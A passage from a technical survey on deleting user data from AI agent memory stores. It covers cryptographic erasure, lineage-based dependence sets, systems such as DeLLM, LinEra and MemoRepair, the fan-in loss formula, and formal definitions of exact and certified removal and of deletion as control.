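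Overwriting a file does not always stop a thief from recovering the old data. Flash drives spread new data across spare cells, so an overwrite may miss the cells that hold the old data. Customers of a cloud service usually can't reach the physical disk. Chandramouli and Hibbard say in their draft that *cryptographic erasure* may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage. The software stores the data encrypted and erases it by destroying the key. The encrypted data stays on the disk, but nobody can read it. The final guidance also classes this as a purge technique, according to NIST's glossary entry *CE*.

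The method is quick because a key is tiny however much data it protects. It can also erase only part of a disk. The draft generally favors sanitizing the whole device, because data may have ended up in areas that a partial erasure misses. But if Monday's message has its own key, the operator can make it unreadable without affecting the record of the dentist's appointment. The summary remains readable unless its key depends on the message's key.

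Cryptographic erasure works only if the software encrypted the data before first writing it to the disk and every copy of the key is gone. The draft warns that software often keeps keys in ordinary files and that backups may contain more copies. Chakraborttii and colleagues note that a key deleted from SQLite, a common database, stays in the database file's unused pages like any other deleted row, so the thief can still find it.

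Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a defence called epoch key rotation, in which the software encrypts a user's deleted embeddings and discards the key. It took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and reduced the recovery of personal details to zero. However, the procedure as specified encrypts the embeddings only when the deletion request arrives, after they have been on the disk in readable form. The NIST draft says not to rely on cryptographic erasure in that situation. Chakraborttii and colleagues accept that anyone who copied the index earlier can still read the old embeddings. Their system also produces a signed receipt for each deletion, but the operator signs it, so an auditor can confirm that the operator logged a key change but not that every copy of the key is gone.

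The encrypted embedding can also remain as a point in the search graph. In a test on 1,000 embeddings, Chakraborttii and colleagues ran queries close to 50 deleted embeddings and compared the results under soft deletion and true removal. The lists of nearest neighbours differed in 95% of cases, because searches still passed through the soft-deleted points. A record that nobody can read may therefore still affect which other memories the agent sees, so it would meet the accessibility standard but not the causal one.

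### When a better cue brings a record back

The main weakness of retrieval tests is that a record can still be stored even when a test fails to retrieve it. The psychologists Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished *available* information, which is still stored, from *accessible* information, which can be retrieved under particular conditions. They read lists of words to 929 high-school students in Toronto, introducing each group of words with a category name such as "weapons". Half the students then saw the category names while recalling the words, and half got a blank sheet.

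On the hardest list, which had 48 words in 48 categories, students given a blank sheet recalled about 16 words, while students given the category names recalled about 35. Guessing could explain very little of the gap, because a category name brought the right word to mind by free association only about 6% of the time. All the students had heard the lists under the same conditions, so those with blank sheets must have had many words in memory that they could not recall. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that nobody can infer what is stored from what a person recalls.

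Words that people have been told to forget can seem to be gone in one test but be recalled in another. In *Forgetting and Remembering in Free Recall*, Woodward and Bjork (1971) told people after each word whether to remember or forget it, and later asked them without warning for all the words. In the first experiment, people recalled so few of the "forget" words that the words seemed to be gone. In the second, the lists were organized by category, and people recalled the "forget" words quite well if the same category also contained words they had been told to remember.

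Even the same cue can give different results each time. Koriat (2000) describes a study in which people tried to recall one list three times in a row, and only about half the words came up all three times. Agents vary too, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. A tester should therefore repeat each question.

An assistant might reveal nothing when someone asks which shops the user avoids, then mention shop A when the user asks about an old refund, because that query happens to fetch the summary. The next question might always retrieve what earlier ones did not, which is a serious objection to any verdict based on questioning the agent.

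One reply to the objection is to specify a strong seeker in advance. A tester can check whether someone with specified disks, keys and tools can recover a record, whereas the question of whether anyone ever could has no clear answer. A strong seeker also depends less on cues. An operator can list and read every row, file and backup in an agent's memory store, though nobody could read the words directly from the students' memories. If nothing in the store contains the record or anything derived from it, a better query will not retrieve it from there. The objection is harder to answer for model weights, which nobody can read through in this way, and where a little further training can sometimes bring back knowledge that seemed gone.

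Cryptographic erasure also protects against tools that don't exist yet. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that any efficient program that could recover meaningful text from the encrypted embeddings would also break AES, the standard cipher they used. So a better version of Vec2Text wouldn't help the thief, as long as every key is gone and no readable copy survives.

The operator still has to decide how strong a seeker to plan for. Always planning for the thief would be wasteful, since a user hiding a birthday present from a relative needs protection only from the relative's questions, and only until the birthday. The NIST draft advises organizations to weigh the cost of recovery, the harm from disclosure and how long the data will remain sensitive, while the standard in privacy law is the means people are reasonably likely to use. For a medical record that stays sensitive for decades, a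 test against the inversion programs of 2026 is too weak, and the operator should destroy the keys or physically remove the embeddings.

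## Finding and removing everything a record influenced

An operator can't meet the causal standard just by searching for the record's words, because some of what came from the record, like the plan to buy from shop B, doesn't repeat them. The operator also has to know what was in the agent's context when it wrote the plan, and the plan's text doesn't show that.

The operator therefore has to start tracking context long before anyone requests a deletion. Each time the agent writes a memory, the software logs what was in the model's context. These logs form the *lineage*, a graph that links each memory to the others that were in context when the agent wrote it. When a deletion request arrives, the software follows the graph from the record, removes the record and everything downstream of it, and rebuilds what it can from the remaining material.

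### The dependence set

Ohrimenko defines what has to go. The *dependence set* of a message m contains m itself, every message the model wrote with m in its context, every message it wrote with one of those in its context, and so on:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every m′ whose context included m.

Deleting m means removing all of Dep(m) from the history and keeping everything else.

Ohrimenko applies this to the eight-message conversation that begins with a user saying they live in Paris. The user writes the odd-numbered messages and the chatbot writes the even-numbered ones. For each reply, the software gives the model the user's latest message and any earlier ones that look relevant.

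| Reply | Messages in its context |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 1, 7 |

Replies 2, 4 and 8 had message 1 in their context, and no later reply had any of those three in its context. Therefore Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}, and messages 3, 5, 6 and 7 stay. A search for "Paris" would have removed only messages 1 and 2, although a reader could work out the city from replies 4 and 8.

The size of the set depends on how the software fills the context. If it always supplied the last five messages, reply 6 would have had message 1 in its context and would have to be deleted too. Ohrimenko lists the same four messages for this case, but the definition also includes reply 6. If the software always included the previous exchange, each reply would depend on the one before, and deleting one message would mean deleting every reply after it.

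Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps contexts small for this reason. It gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the user's latest one, and records them in a graph. In one test, 100 invented people each told the chatbot ten facts and then asked it to forget one. DeLLM correctly answered every question about the facts to be forgotten before the deletion and 2.5% of them afterwards. Chatbots that had the whole conversation in context and were only told to forget still answered at least 96%. DeLLM lost none of the facts the users wanted to keep.

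DeLLM's main drawback is that its small context can lower accuracy, even for users who never delete anything. On a benchmark of everyday conversations, it answered 79% of questions correctly with one model and 69% with another, compared with 84% and 76% when the same models were given the full context. On a much longer list of facts about fictional authors, it did better than the full context, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to read.

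Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message whose embedding was close to the unwanted fact. To remove the fact as thoroughly as DeLLM did, this method had to delete so many messages that accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 25.8%. Lineage was clearly better here, but the test favored it because users stated separate facts, one per message, and the store held no summaries. Ohrimenko suggests treating a summary as another derived message and regenerating it when one of its sources is deleted, but the experiments don't cover this.

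### Why the influence stays among the descendants

Ameur and colleagues apply the same idea to a store full of summaries and extracted facts. Under their *sound rule*, a memory's parents are everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory: the new messages, the recent conversation and the search results. The software needs access only to the prompt, so the rule works even when the model's internals are inaccessible.

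They prove that a record cannot influence anything outside its descendants. What a model writes depends only on its context, its weights and the random numbers it uses to pick words. Take any memory that does not descend from Monday's message. None of its parents can be the message or descend from it, since the memory would then be a descendant too. Its context therefore holds only other original messages and earlier non-descendants. If Monday's message did not influence those earlier memories, it did not influence this one either. The first such memory the agent wrote has only other original messages as parents, so the claim holds for it, and then for each later one in turn.

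Ameur and colleagues name three things the proof leaves out: what the weights already contain, what other messages say, and what someone copied out of the system before the request. The proof also assumes that the agent's inputs are independent, but they stop being independent once the agent acts. If the assistant buys the kettle from shop B because of Monday's message, shop B sends a receipt. The receipt enters the memory store as a new input with no parents and remains after the message is deleted, although it would probably not exist without the message. An operator could narrow this gap by recording each purchase as a derived item and the receipt as its child. Ohrimenko leaves tool calls to future work.

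Other messages can still reveal a deleted secret. In *MemCut*, a model that read the evidence left after this kind of deletion worked out 85–99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model. But for each secret, the benchmark's designers had written eight ordinary messages that together implied it, so these figures don't show how often real secrets can be inferred this way. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) describes the same problem in databases, giving the example of a deleted salary that someone can infer from the remaining fields.

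### Keys made from other keys

Copies of the descendants may remain in backups and unused parts of the disk, and destroying the key to Monday's message doesn't make the summary unreadable. LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, solves this by computing each memory's key from the keys of its parents. For Monday's summary, with the software's cryptographic details left out, the key is

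k(summary) = H(k(shop A), k(dentist), k(allergy), r),

where H is a one-way function and r is a secret value belonging to the summary alone. Without the key to the shop A message, nobody can compute the summary's key. The weekly profile's key depends on the summary's, so the profile becomes unreadable too. Because of r, the operator can also erase a faulty summary without touching the messages behind it.

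The keys to the original messages come from a *puncturable pseudorandom function*. A single secret seed generates two more, each of those generates two more, and so on down a tree with one key at the end of each branch. To delete a message, the software discards the seeds on the path to its key and keeps those of the neighbouring branches. It can still compute every other key but can never recompute that one. LinEra's tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 seeds to those the software has to keep. The descendants become unreadable wherever their copies are, so the software doesn't have to track them down. It encrypts embeddings in blocks whose keys depend on the memories in them, so old copies of those blocks become unreadable too.

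Ameur and colleagues prove that an attacker who copies every file ever written, and later steals the current keys, learns nothing about the content of the forgotten record or its descendants. The attacker can still see the shape of the graph, including how many children the record had. The guarantee does not cover the computer's working memory at the moment of deletion, so the operator has to clear a live session's plans and caches separately.

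To test the system, they planted 71 secrets, such as a new door code, in ten very long conversations from a public benchmark. An open model with 7 billion parameters wrote the memories. After the request to forget the 71 messages, the attacker received every file and the current keys. The attacker searched the readable memories and raw bytes for the exact secret, tried to match leftover embeddings to the right sentence among 100 candidates, and looked for readable descendants that mentioned the secret's topic.

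| Deletion method | Secrets leaked, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| Lineage keys, parents guessed by similarity | 13 (topic only) |
| Lineage keys, sound rule | 0 |

All 67 leaks came from text the model had written. For 60 of the secrets, the exact code or name was still readable in a summary or extracted fact. Sharing one key across several sessions, as in the epoch scheme of Chakraborttii and colleagues, also resulted in 67 leaks.

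The zero is less surprising given how the tests were designed. One test examines only descendants, and the sound rule makes every descendant unreadable. Each secret also appeared in only one planted message, so no other message could reveal it. The result shows that the software provides the guarantee that was proved, but not that it would erase a secret a real user had mentioned several times over a year.

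### What happened in mem0

Ameur and colleagues also ran mem0, the open-source memory software whose history table keeps deleted text. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, and it stored 11 memories. They then deleted the secrets using mem0's intended method, which is to search for each topic and delete every match. This removed three memories, and none of the remaining memories mentioned a secret. But all three secrets were still in the files of both the history database and the database that holds the embeddings.

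With lineage keys, the attacker found nothing, but only one of the 11 memories survived. Mem0 gives the model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, so the model had a forgotten message in its context for almost every memory it extracted. In a run with 60 messages, ordinary deletion left six secrets in the history database. With lineage keys, no secrets remained there, but only three of 130 memories survived.

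### The fan-in law

A short calculation predicts how much an agent loses. Let f be the number of original messages behind a memory, including those that reached it through earlier summaries. Ameur and colleagues call this number the *fan-in*. Suppose users forget each message with probability p, independently of the others. One message survives with probability 1 − p, and the memory survives only if all f messages do:

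P(memory survives) = (1 − p)^f.

For p = 1% and f = 4, this is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, so the agent loses about 3.9% of such memories. For f = 180, it is 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.164, so the agent loses about 84%. A memory derived from 69 messages is about as likely to be lost as kept.

In the ten conversations, memories that the model wrote from four turns at a time had a mean fan-in of 3.8, and forgetting 1% of the turns erased 3.8% of these memories. Memories that it wrote from whole sessions had a mean fan-in of 181.5, and the same deletions erased 73.0% of those memories.

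The second figure is lower than the formula gives for the mean fan-in because fan-ins vary widely. For example, two memories with fan-ins of 10 and 350 also average 180, but the first has a 10% chance of being lost and the second 97%, so the average loss is 53% instead of 84%. When Ameur and colleagues averaged the formula over the actual fan-ins, the predicted loss was 77.2%. The remaining four-point difference may be due to chance, since they drew only three random sets of deletions and memories from one conversation share many of their sources.

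A session in these conversations has only about 22 turns, so most of the messages a derived memory depends on must come from outside the session. Before writing about a session, the software retrieves the three most similar earlier memories, and the new memory then also depends on every message behind those three. In a smaller run, forgetting 1% of turns erased 74.8% of derived memories, but the figure would have been 18.9% if the model had been given only the session it was summarising.

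Real deletions are unlikely to be independent. A user who regrets a conversation may delete ten messages from the same evening. These will share many descendants, so the agent should lose less than it would from ten deletions scattered over a year.

### Short windows and second attempts

Given the formula, an obvious remedy is to show the model less when it writes. Ameur and colleagues had it extract facts from four consecutive turns without seeing any earlier memories. They also tried *re-derivation*, in which the same model writes the lost memories again from what survives. The new memories have only surviving parents, so the erasure guarantee still holds.

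The table gives the results for the larger model. The answer score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The score covers only questions whose supporting messages survived.

| | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Memories erased, 1% of turns forgotten | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories erased, 10% of turns forgotten | 99.6% | 32.7% |
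| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score, 1% forgotten | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, after re-derivation | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Answer score, 10% forgotten | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| The same, after re-derivation | 27.3 | 31.9 |

With whole sessions, forgetting one turn in a hundred halved the agent's score. Re-derivation restored the score, but the model had to reprocess 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics card. With short windows, it had to redo 57 short extracts to recover about one point.

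Short windows also gave better answers before any deletion, so their main drawbacks in these tests were more calls to the model and nearly twice as many stored memories. They might work less well in an agent that is supposed to notice slow changes, because a model that sees four turns at a time can't record that a user has been sleeping badly since March. Short windows also make lineage more important, because with them the model copied the exact secret into a memory for 68 of the 71 messages, compared with 60 when it summarised whole sessions.

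A product that keeps only extracts and discards the conversations can delete the profile but can't re-derive it, because it no longer has the source text. Even a rebuilt memory may differ from what the reference agent would have written, which matters under the counterfactual standard.

### Withdrawing first and repairing afterwards

Rebuilding takes time, and an agent that keeps working in the meantime may act on the old summaries. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore withdraws the record and everything derived from it before repairing anything. It then builds replacements from the surviving material and tests them. A replacement returns to service only after it and everything it builds on have passed, so the weekly profile has to wait for the daily summary.

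Some repairs aren't worth their cost. MemoRepair gives each one a value and a cost, and chooses the set with the highest total of

value − λ × cost,

where a higher λ makes the operator thriftier. A chosen repair must come with every repair it depends on. Say that λ is 1, that the summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 2, and that the profile has a value of 4 and a cost of 1. The summary scores −1 by itself, but the profile scores 3 and can't do without it, so the software rebuilds both for a total of 2. Zhao and colleagues show that a standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly.

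In tests on records of tool use and of long tasks, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent after a deletion, correction or change of tool. MemoRepair left none, because it withdraws them all first. It also recovered 91–94% of what attempting every repair would have recovered, at 57–76% of the cost.

Those recovery figures sound better than they are for deletions. After deletions, MemoRepair returned only 22.4% of the items it had a repair method for on one benchmark, and 5.1% on the other. Attempting every repair would have returned 24.6% and 5.5%. Many of the items needed the deleted record as an input. The rates were higher for corrections, at 45.1% and 33.1%, because a correction supplies a replacement record. Ameur and colleagues had more success with re-derivation because a model can still summarise a conversation well with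 one message left out.

All of this depends on complete lineage. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links in the graph at random, 17.7% of the affected items remained in use, because a missing link also hides whatever lies beyond it. Many agents already in use have no such graph. Ding and colleagues point out that systems that compress old memories into summaries may have destroyed the lineage that a deletion would need. If a summary's origin is unknown, the only safe assumption is that it depends on everything the agent had received when the summary was written.

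### What could have influenced a memory and what did

The sound rule treats a memory as derived from everything the model could see when writing it, including messages the model ignored. In the smaller run, LinEra erased 526 items to forget 35 secrets. A user who deletes a remark about shop A could also lose a note about a nut allergy, and could fairly object that the two are unrelated. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in computer security. Any word in a prompt may slightly affect any later word, so a system that marks everything a suspicious input could have affected soon marks nearly everything.

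Ameur and colleagues tested a narrower *attributed rule*, which treats only the three items in the context with embeddings closest to a new memory's as its sources. In the smaller run, it erased 56 items, compared with 526 under the sound rule. When users had the agent forget 1% of turns, its search found material from the right session for 61.6% of questions, compared with 18.9% under the sound rule and 63.2% with no forgetting. But the attributed rule leaked the topics of three secrets out of 35 in that run, and 13 out of 71 with the larger model. The rule can miss a summary that includes a detail but is mostly about something else, because the two embeddings are not close enough. The topic may be all that a user wants to hide, such as an illness or a job interview. With four-turn windows, the attributed rule leaked nothing, but Ameur and colleagues still advise against claiming that it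 erases derived data.

Choosing parents by similarity is crude, and a better method might look at what the model did with each input. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, examine the candidates and prove that none of them can guarantee an absence of influence:

- **Small changes.** Štorek and colleagues measure how far the output shifts when they slightly alter an input's embedding. If Monday's message has made the model almost certain of shop B, small alterations barely matter, although a different message would have changed the choice.
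- **Removal.** Taking out the summary and checking whether the choice changes fails if the flatmate's note says the same thing, as in the cases of overdetermination discussed earlier.
- **Attention.** A model computes how much weight to give each part of its context. An input can get almost none and still matter, because its content helps to set that weight. A warning in the same place might have attracted attention and changed the answer.

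The first two failures were clear in tests. Xu and colleagues scored each method on how well it distinguished used inputs from unused ones, where 50 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect. Removal scored 93–97 on prompts where the input appeared once, but 54–69 after they added two more copies. The measure from Štorek and colleagues scored at most 75 on the models' most confident answers. The attention failure was only theoretical, because every input that mattered in the data they checked had received noticeable attention.

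Their own tool, Sightline, learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. When set to miss about 1% of real influences on average, it ruled out 44–66% of the inputs that had no influence. Three language models produced the labels by judging whether the output visibly reflected the input, so an influence too subtle for them to detect would be labelled as no influence.

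Sightline's data also give some indication of how inaccurate the sound rule is. Only 12–14% of the inputs in these prompts had no effect on the output, but that doesn't show the objection is minor. The prompts came from ordinary programs and had one or two inputs each, which the programmer presumably included for a reason. A model that extracts one fact from a 22-turn session has far more input to ignore.

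A 1% error rate is also more serious in a memory store than in a single prompt. If a record influenced 50 later memories and the tool missed each link independently 1% of the time, it would miss at least one in about 39% of cases. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with missing links suggests how far such errors can spread. A simulation in *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also found that attribution needs stricter settings as memories build on memories.

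An operator can reasonably accept these errors when a user has only changed their mind about a shop, because a leftover does little harm and losing the allergy note could do a lot. For a secret or a planted instruction, the sound rule is safer, with short windows to limit the damage.

An operator can also shorten the list of parents without trusting the attribution. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that picks out the messages that seem to have influenced an answer, then has the model rewrite the answer using only those messages. The new answers are about as useful as the old ones. If the assistant wrote its memories this way, a fact about the nut allergy would have the allergy message as its parent and would survive the deletion of Monday's remark. A wrong guess about influence would make the memory worse, but the words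 of the excluded messages could not leak into it. The choice of messages might still reveal a little about the excluded ones, because the software processes all of them when choosing. Writing each memory twice also adds to the operator's costs.

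## Defining the agent that never saw the record

An operator can use lineage to find which memories might have come from Monday's message. To apply the counterfactual standard, the operator also has to know what the reference agent would be like, but nobody can inspect that agent because it never existed.

Researchers first faced this problem with trained models. In 2015 Cao and Yang coined the term *machine unlearning* for removing the effect of some training data from a model without fully retraining it. Neel and colleagues describe Cao and Yang's notion of deletion as deterministic, which suits only highly structured kinds of model. Most training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and there is no single retrained model to match.

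### Exact removal

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, therefore compared probabilities instead of individual models. A member of the team had received an email from the UK Biobank, a health database with half a million participants, saying that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Researchers had already trained thousands of models on the database.

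Let D be a dataset, D₋ᵢ the same dataset without record i, A the training procedure and R the deletion procedure. R performs *exact removal* if, for every dataset and every record,

R(D, A(D), i) has the same distribution as A(D₋ᵢ).

Deletion and retraining without the record are then equally likely to produce any given model. An assistant that meets this definition buys from shop B with the same probability as the reference agent, although on a given day one may pick shop B and the other shop A.

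Retraining without the record always satisfies the definition, so the only difficulty is the computing time. Ginart and colleagues made deletion over 100 times faster on average for k-means, a method that sorts data into groups around central points. In one version, the software rounds the central points to a grid. When someone asks for a deletion, it checks whether the rounded points would have been different without that person's data. Usually they would not, so the software leaves them unchanged.

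Exact removal protects only the deleted record. Ginart and colleagues point out that a system could print its entire dataset for anyone to read and still support deletion, as long as it stopped printing the deleted record.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small mismatch between the updated model and one retrained without the record, and they quantify it. They first show that the updated model can reveal the deleted record even when its weights are close to the retrained model's. In their example, a model has one weight for each record, and the weight is zero unless the record was in the training data. If a deletion procedure shrinks the weight to nearly zero, anyone who sees that it isn't exactly zero knows the record was there. Similarly, a summary that says "[removed]" where it used to mention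 shop A differs from a clean summary by only a few characters, but those characters reveal that someone deleted something.

Their definition of *certified removal* limits how much the probabilities can differ. For every dataset, every record and every set T of possible models,

P(updated model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ, and

P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(updated model is in T) + δ.

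The probability of any outcome after deletion can be at most e^ε times its probability after retraining, plus δ, and the same limit applies with the two swapped. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so the larger probability can exceed the smaller by at most 10.5% of the smaller, plus δ. If ε and δ are both zero, removal is exact.

For simple linear models, Guo and colleagues correct the weights in one step, bringing them close to what retraining would produce. They also add random noise during training to hide the remaining error. The errors add up over successive deletions, so the software keeps a running total and retrains the model once the noise can no longer hide it. A correction is about a thousand times faster than retraining. However, the definition limits only what remains of a record, not the computation needed to remove it. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022)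 designed training data whose deletion quickly pushes the total error past what the noise can hide, so an attacker can force the operator to retrain often.

### What ε and δ mean for the kettle

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an assistant once held the record and deleted it, or never had it. The observer then sees one outcome. If δ is zero, Bayes' rule caps the observer's belief that the record was once there at

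e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

This is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, barely better than a coin toss, and 73.1% for ε = 1, which would be a serious leak if the record were a diagnosis.

In the kettle example, the probabilities of a purchase from shop B are 90% for the agent that had the record and 50% for the agent that never saw it. Their ratio is 1.8, which has a natural logarithm of 0.59. But the definition covers every outcome, including a purchase from shop A, which has probabilities of 10% and 50%. That ratio is 5, so ε must be at least ln 5 ≈ 1.61. A purchase from shop A is more informative because it lowers the observer's belief that the record was there from 50% to 17%, whereas a purchase from shop B raises it only to 64%.

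An operator could also claim a smaller ε and make up the difference with δ:

| ε | Highest possible belief that the record was there, if δ = 0 | Smallest δ that covers the kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.23 |
| 1.61 | 83.3% | 0 |

A claim of "ε = 0.1" therefore means little without its δ. It also matters whether the bound applies in both directions. Cohen and colleagues note that some definitions of unlearning, including Ginart and colleagues' approximate definition, only limit how much more likely an outcome can be after deletion than after retraining. Under such a one-sided bound, the kettle example needs an ε of only 0.59.

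For secrets, δ usually matters more than ε. A reference agent would guess one of the planted session tokens only about once in 5.6 billion tries. If the real agent reveals the token in one conversation out of 10,000, then with δ at zero, ε would have to be about 13, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The alternative is a δ of about 0.0001, roughly the chance that the agent reveals the secret despite the deletion. At that rate, an operator that handled a million such deletions could expect about a hundred leaks if each user had one more conversation.

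*Differential privacy* guarantees that adding or removing any one record barely changes the result of training. Guo and colleagues point out that a model trained this way needs no deletion procedure, because it never depended much on any one record. A personal assistant can't avoid deletion this way. If one remark is supposed to move it from 50% to 90%, as in the kettle example, its behaviour depends on that remark with an ε of at least 1.61 before anyone asks for a deletion.

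### Whole states and outputs

The bounds on separate outputs can add up. If ten purchases are independent and each meets ε = 0.1, an observer who sees all ten may learn as much as a bound of ε = 1 allows. A bound on the agent's whole state avoids this problem. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) explains that the (ε, δ) bound still holds after any further processing. If the two agents' states are within the bound, so is a year of purchases based on them, provided that both agents face the same world from then on.

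With Neel and colleagues' techniques, the operator publishes a copy of the model with noise added. The weaker guarantee lets the operator keep the noiseless original as a secret state and start each new deletion from it, while the stricter one requires starting from the noisy copy. For one broad class of training problems, the techniques gave useful results only with a secret state. The operator then has to keep that state secure, because anyone who steals it gets a model that the guarantee doesn't cover.

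Cohen and colleagues prefer to restrict the whole state because an operator whose system behaves correctly today could publish its stored state tomorrow. A reader of certificates should check whether a certificate covers the system's state or only its behavior, because the literature is inconsistent. In *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) attribute their definition of certified removal to Guo and colleagues, but they apply the bound to a model's prediction on one input at a time, whereas Guo and colleagues apply it to the model itself.

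Comparing outputs also depends on choosing the right inputs. Hsu and colleagues altered forgotten images too slightly for a person to notice. For more than 7% of the forgotten images in a standard collection, they found altered copies that the unlearned model still tended to recognise but a retrained model did not. Two retrained models also differ from each other, but these disagreements leaned towards recognising the deleted images. A tester of the shopping assistant should therefore try misspellings of shop A, its old name and its sister company, as well as the question the operator prepared for.

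The definitions compare the agent after deletion with the reference agent, but they don't limit what someone can learn by comparing the agent before and after deletion. Even if the agent after deletion matches the reference agent exactly (ε = 0), a relative who notices that the assistant avoided shop A until Tuesday and began buying there on Wednesday can guess what the user deleted. Neel and colleagues prevent this by adding enough noise that the published model never depends much on any one record, but an assistant can't use that approach.

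### Why the finished model cannot prove it

A developer can't prove that it removed data by showing an auditor the finished model, because different data can produce identical weights. The developer might instead offer the training log, which lists the data used at each step and the weights before and after that step. The auditor could rerun any step and check the result.

Thudi and colleagues show how a developer could forge such a log. At each step, the training software averages the corrections computed from a batch of examples. A different batch, without the deleted record, may give almost the same average. The developer tries many such batches, picks the one with the closest average, writes it into the log in place of the real one and leaves the model unchanged. With batches of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the weights after a forged step were within about 0.000001 of the recorded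 ones. Larger batches made forgery easier. The auditor can't insist on a perfect match, because rerunning a genuine step on different hardware also changes the numbers slightly.

Thudi and colleagues tested individual steps in a very small network, and they accept that a stricter check might catch these forgeries. Their proof that such forgeries exist is more general. They suggest that auditors could check the procedure itself through verifiable computation, in which a program produces a cryptographic proof that it ran as stated. Mercuri and colleagues similarly propose that every unlearning method should come with a certificate that gives an auditor enough information, such as source code, to repeat a past removal.

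Thudi and colleagues also argue that unlearning is badly defined if a developer can satisfy the definition by doing nothing. Cohen and colleagues disagree, because sometimes nothing needs doing, as when a deleted record had no effect on the rounded cluster centers in k-means. Their reply seems right about the definition, but an auditor still can't tell an honest developer who had nothing to change from a dishonest one who skipped the work. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that definitions based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, and replaces the retrained model with a statistical test of whether the results are independent of the deleted data.

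An agent's logs have the same weakness. After a deletion request, an operator could edit the lineage so that the line "avoids shop A" seems to come from the flatmate's note. An outsider who kept a copy of the log from before the request could detect the change, but nobody can rule out a secret copy of the whole memory store. Garg and colleagues therefore assume an honest operator and ask only how that operator can know its system deletes properly.

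### What stays fixed

The definitions of exact and certified removal leave the other rows of a dataset unchanged when one is taken out, so they assume that everyone else would have contributed the same data anyway. This is reasonable for a health database, where one patient's records don't depend on another's. But people who use a shared service respond to each other, so one person's absence could change what the others contribute.

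Garg and colleagues imagine a world in which the user stays silent, as in the example of the flatmate's note, while Cohen and colleagues keep other people's messages as they were. Garg and colleagues also require that the service's memory and everything other people have seen, taken together, look the same as in the silent world. Cohen and colleagues call this requirement *deletion as confidentiality*. Their own definition, *deletion as control*, covers only the service's memory.

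A public bulletin board shows the difference. Alice posts "Shop A sold me a broken kettle". Bob copies her words into a post of his own. Alice then deletes her account, and the board removes her post but keeps Bob's.

If the whole world runs again without Alice, Bob has nothing to copy, and the board is empty. The real board holds Bob's post, so it fails this definition. Removing the post would not help, because Bob would still have read Alice's words, which he never does in the rerun. No public board can meet this definition, since a public board exists to show people's posts to others. Under deletion as control, Bob's post arrives in both worlds, so the board holds only that post in both and passes. Alice can stop the board from using her words further, but she can't undo what they have already led other people to do.

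Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, also wanted a definition that public services could meet. Under their definition, someone who knows only what people other than Alice have seen must be able to reconstruct the service's memory after her data is deleted. The service then holds no information about Alice that the rest of the world lacks. An operator could publish a program that does the reconstruction, and auditors could test it.

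Cohen and colleagues object that this definition permits too much. A board that tracks which posts people have read could keep those posts after their authors delete them, since the readers' knowledge is enough to reconstruct them. Godin and Lamontagne's own example board doesn't track reading, so it has to delete the posts. But an assistant logs every reply it sends, so under this definition it could keep anything it had once repeated to a flatmate.

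The table shows whether each course of events would count against the board, but strictly, the definitions apply to the board's software over all possible courses of events.

| What happened | Garg and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues | Godin and Lamontagne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody read Alice's post, and the board deleted it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bob read it, and the board deleted it | Fails | Passes | Passes |
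| Bob copied it, and the board deleted only Alice's post | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bob read it, and the board keeps all posts that anyone has read | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Deletion as control requires that the operator be able to explain the system's actual state without Alice, using random choices about as likely as the real ones, rather than directly comparing two sets of probabilities. For example, suppose a service stores one bit, sets it by a coin toss, and flips it whenever it receives a 1. After Alice sends a 1, the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The opposite toss would have produced the same bit without her message and was just as likely, so the service can ignore her deletion request and still satisfy the definition. This is harmless as long as nobody kept a record of the toss.

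Cohen and colleagues also accept that a developer can comply with a deletion request by doing nothing if the model was trained with differential privacy on many people's data. Differential privacy's guarantee applies to one person at a time. If everyone in the dataset asks for deletion, the model still works as well as before, whereas under exact removal it should perform like a model trained on no data.

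### History independence

The board passes only if its storage doesn't reveal that Alice was once on it. A tombstone on the disk shows that an entry was there and sometimes reveals a little about it. Storage is *history independent* if its physical layout reveals only its present contents and not how they came about. An alphabetical list, for example, looks the same whether Alice was never in it or was added and later removed. It is slow to update, because inserting one name may mean moving many others, but faster designs exist.

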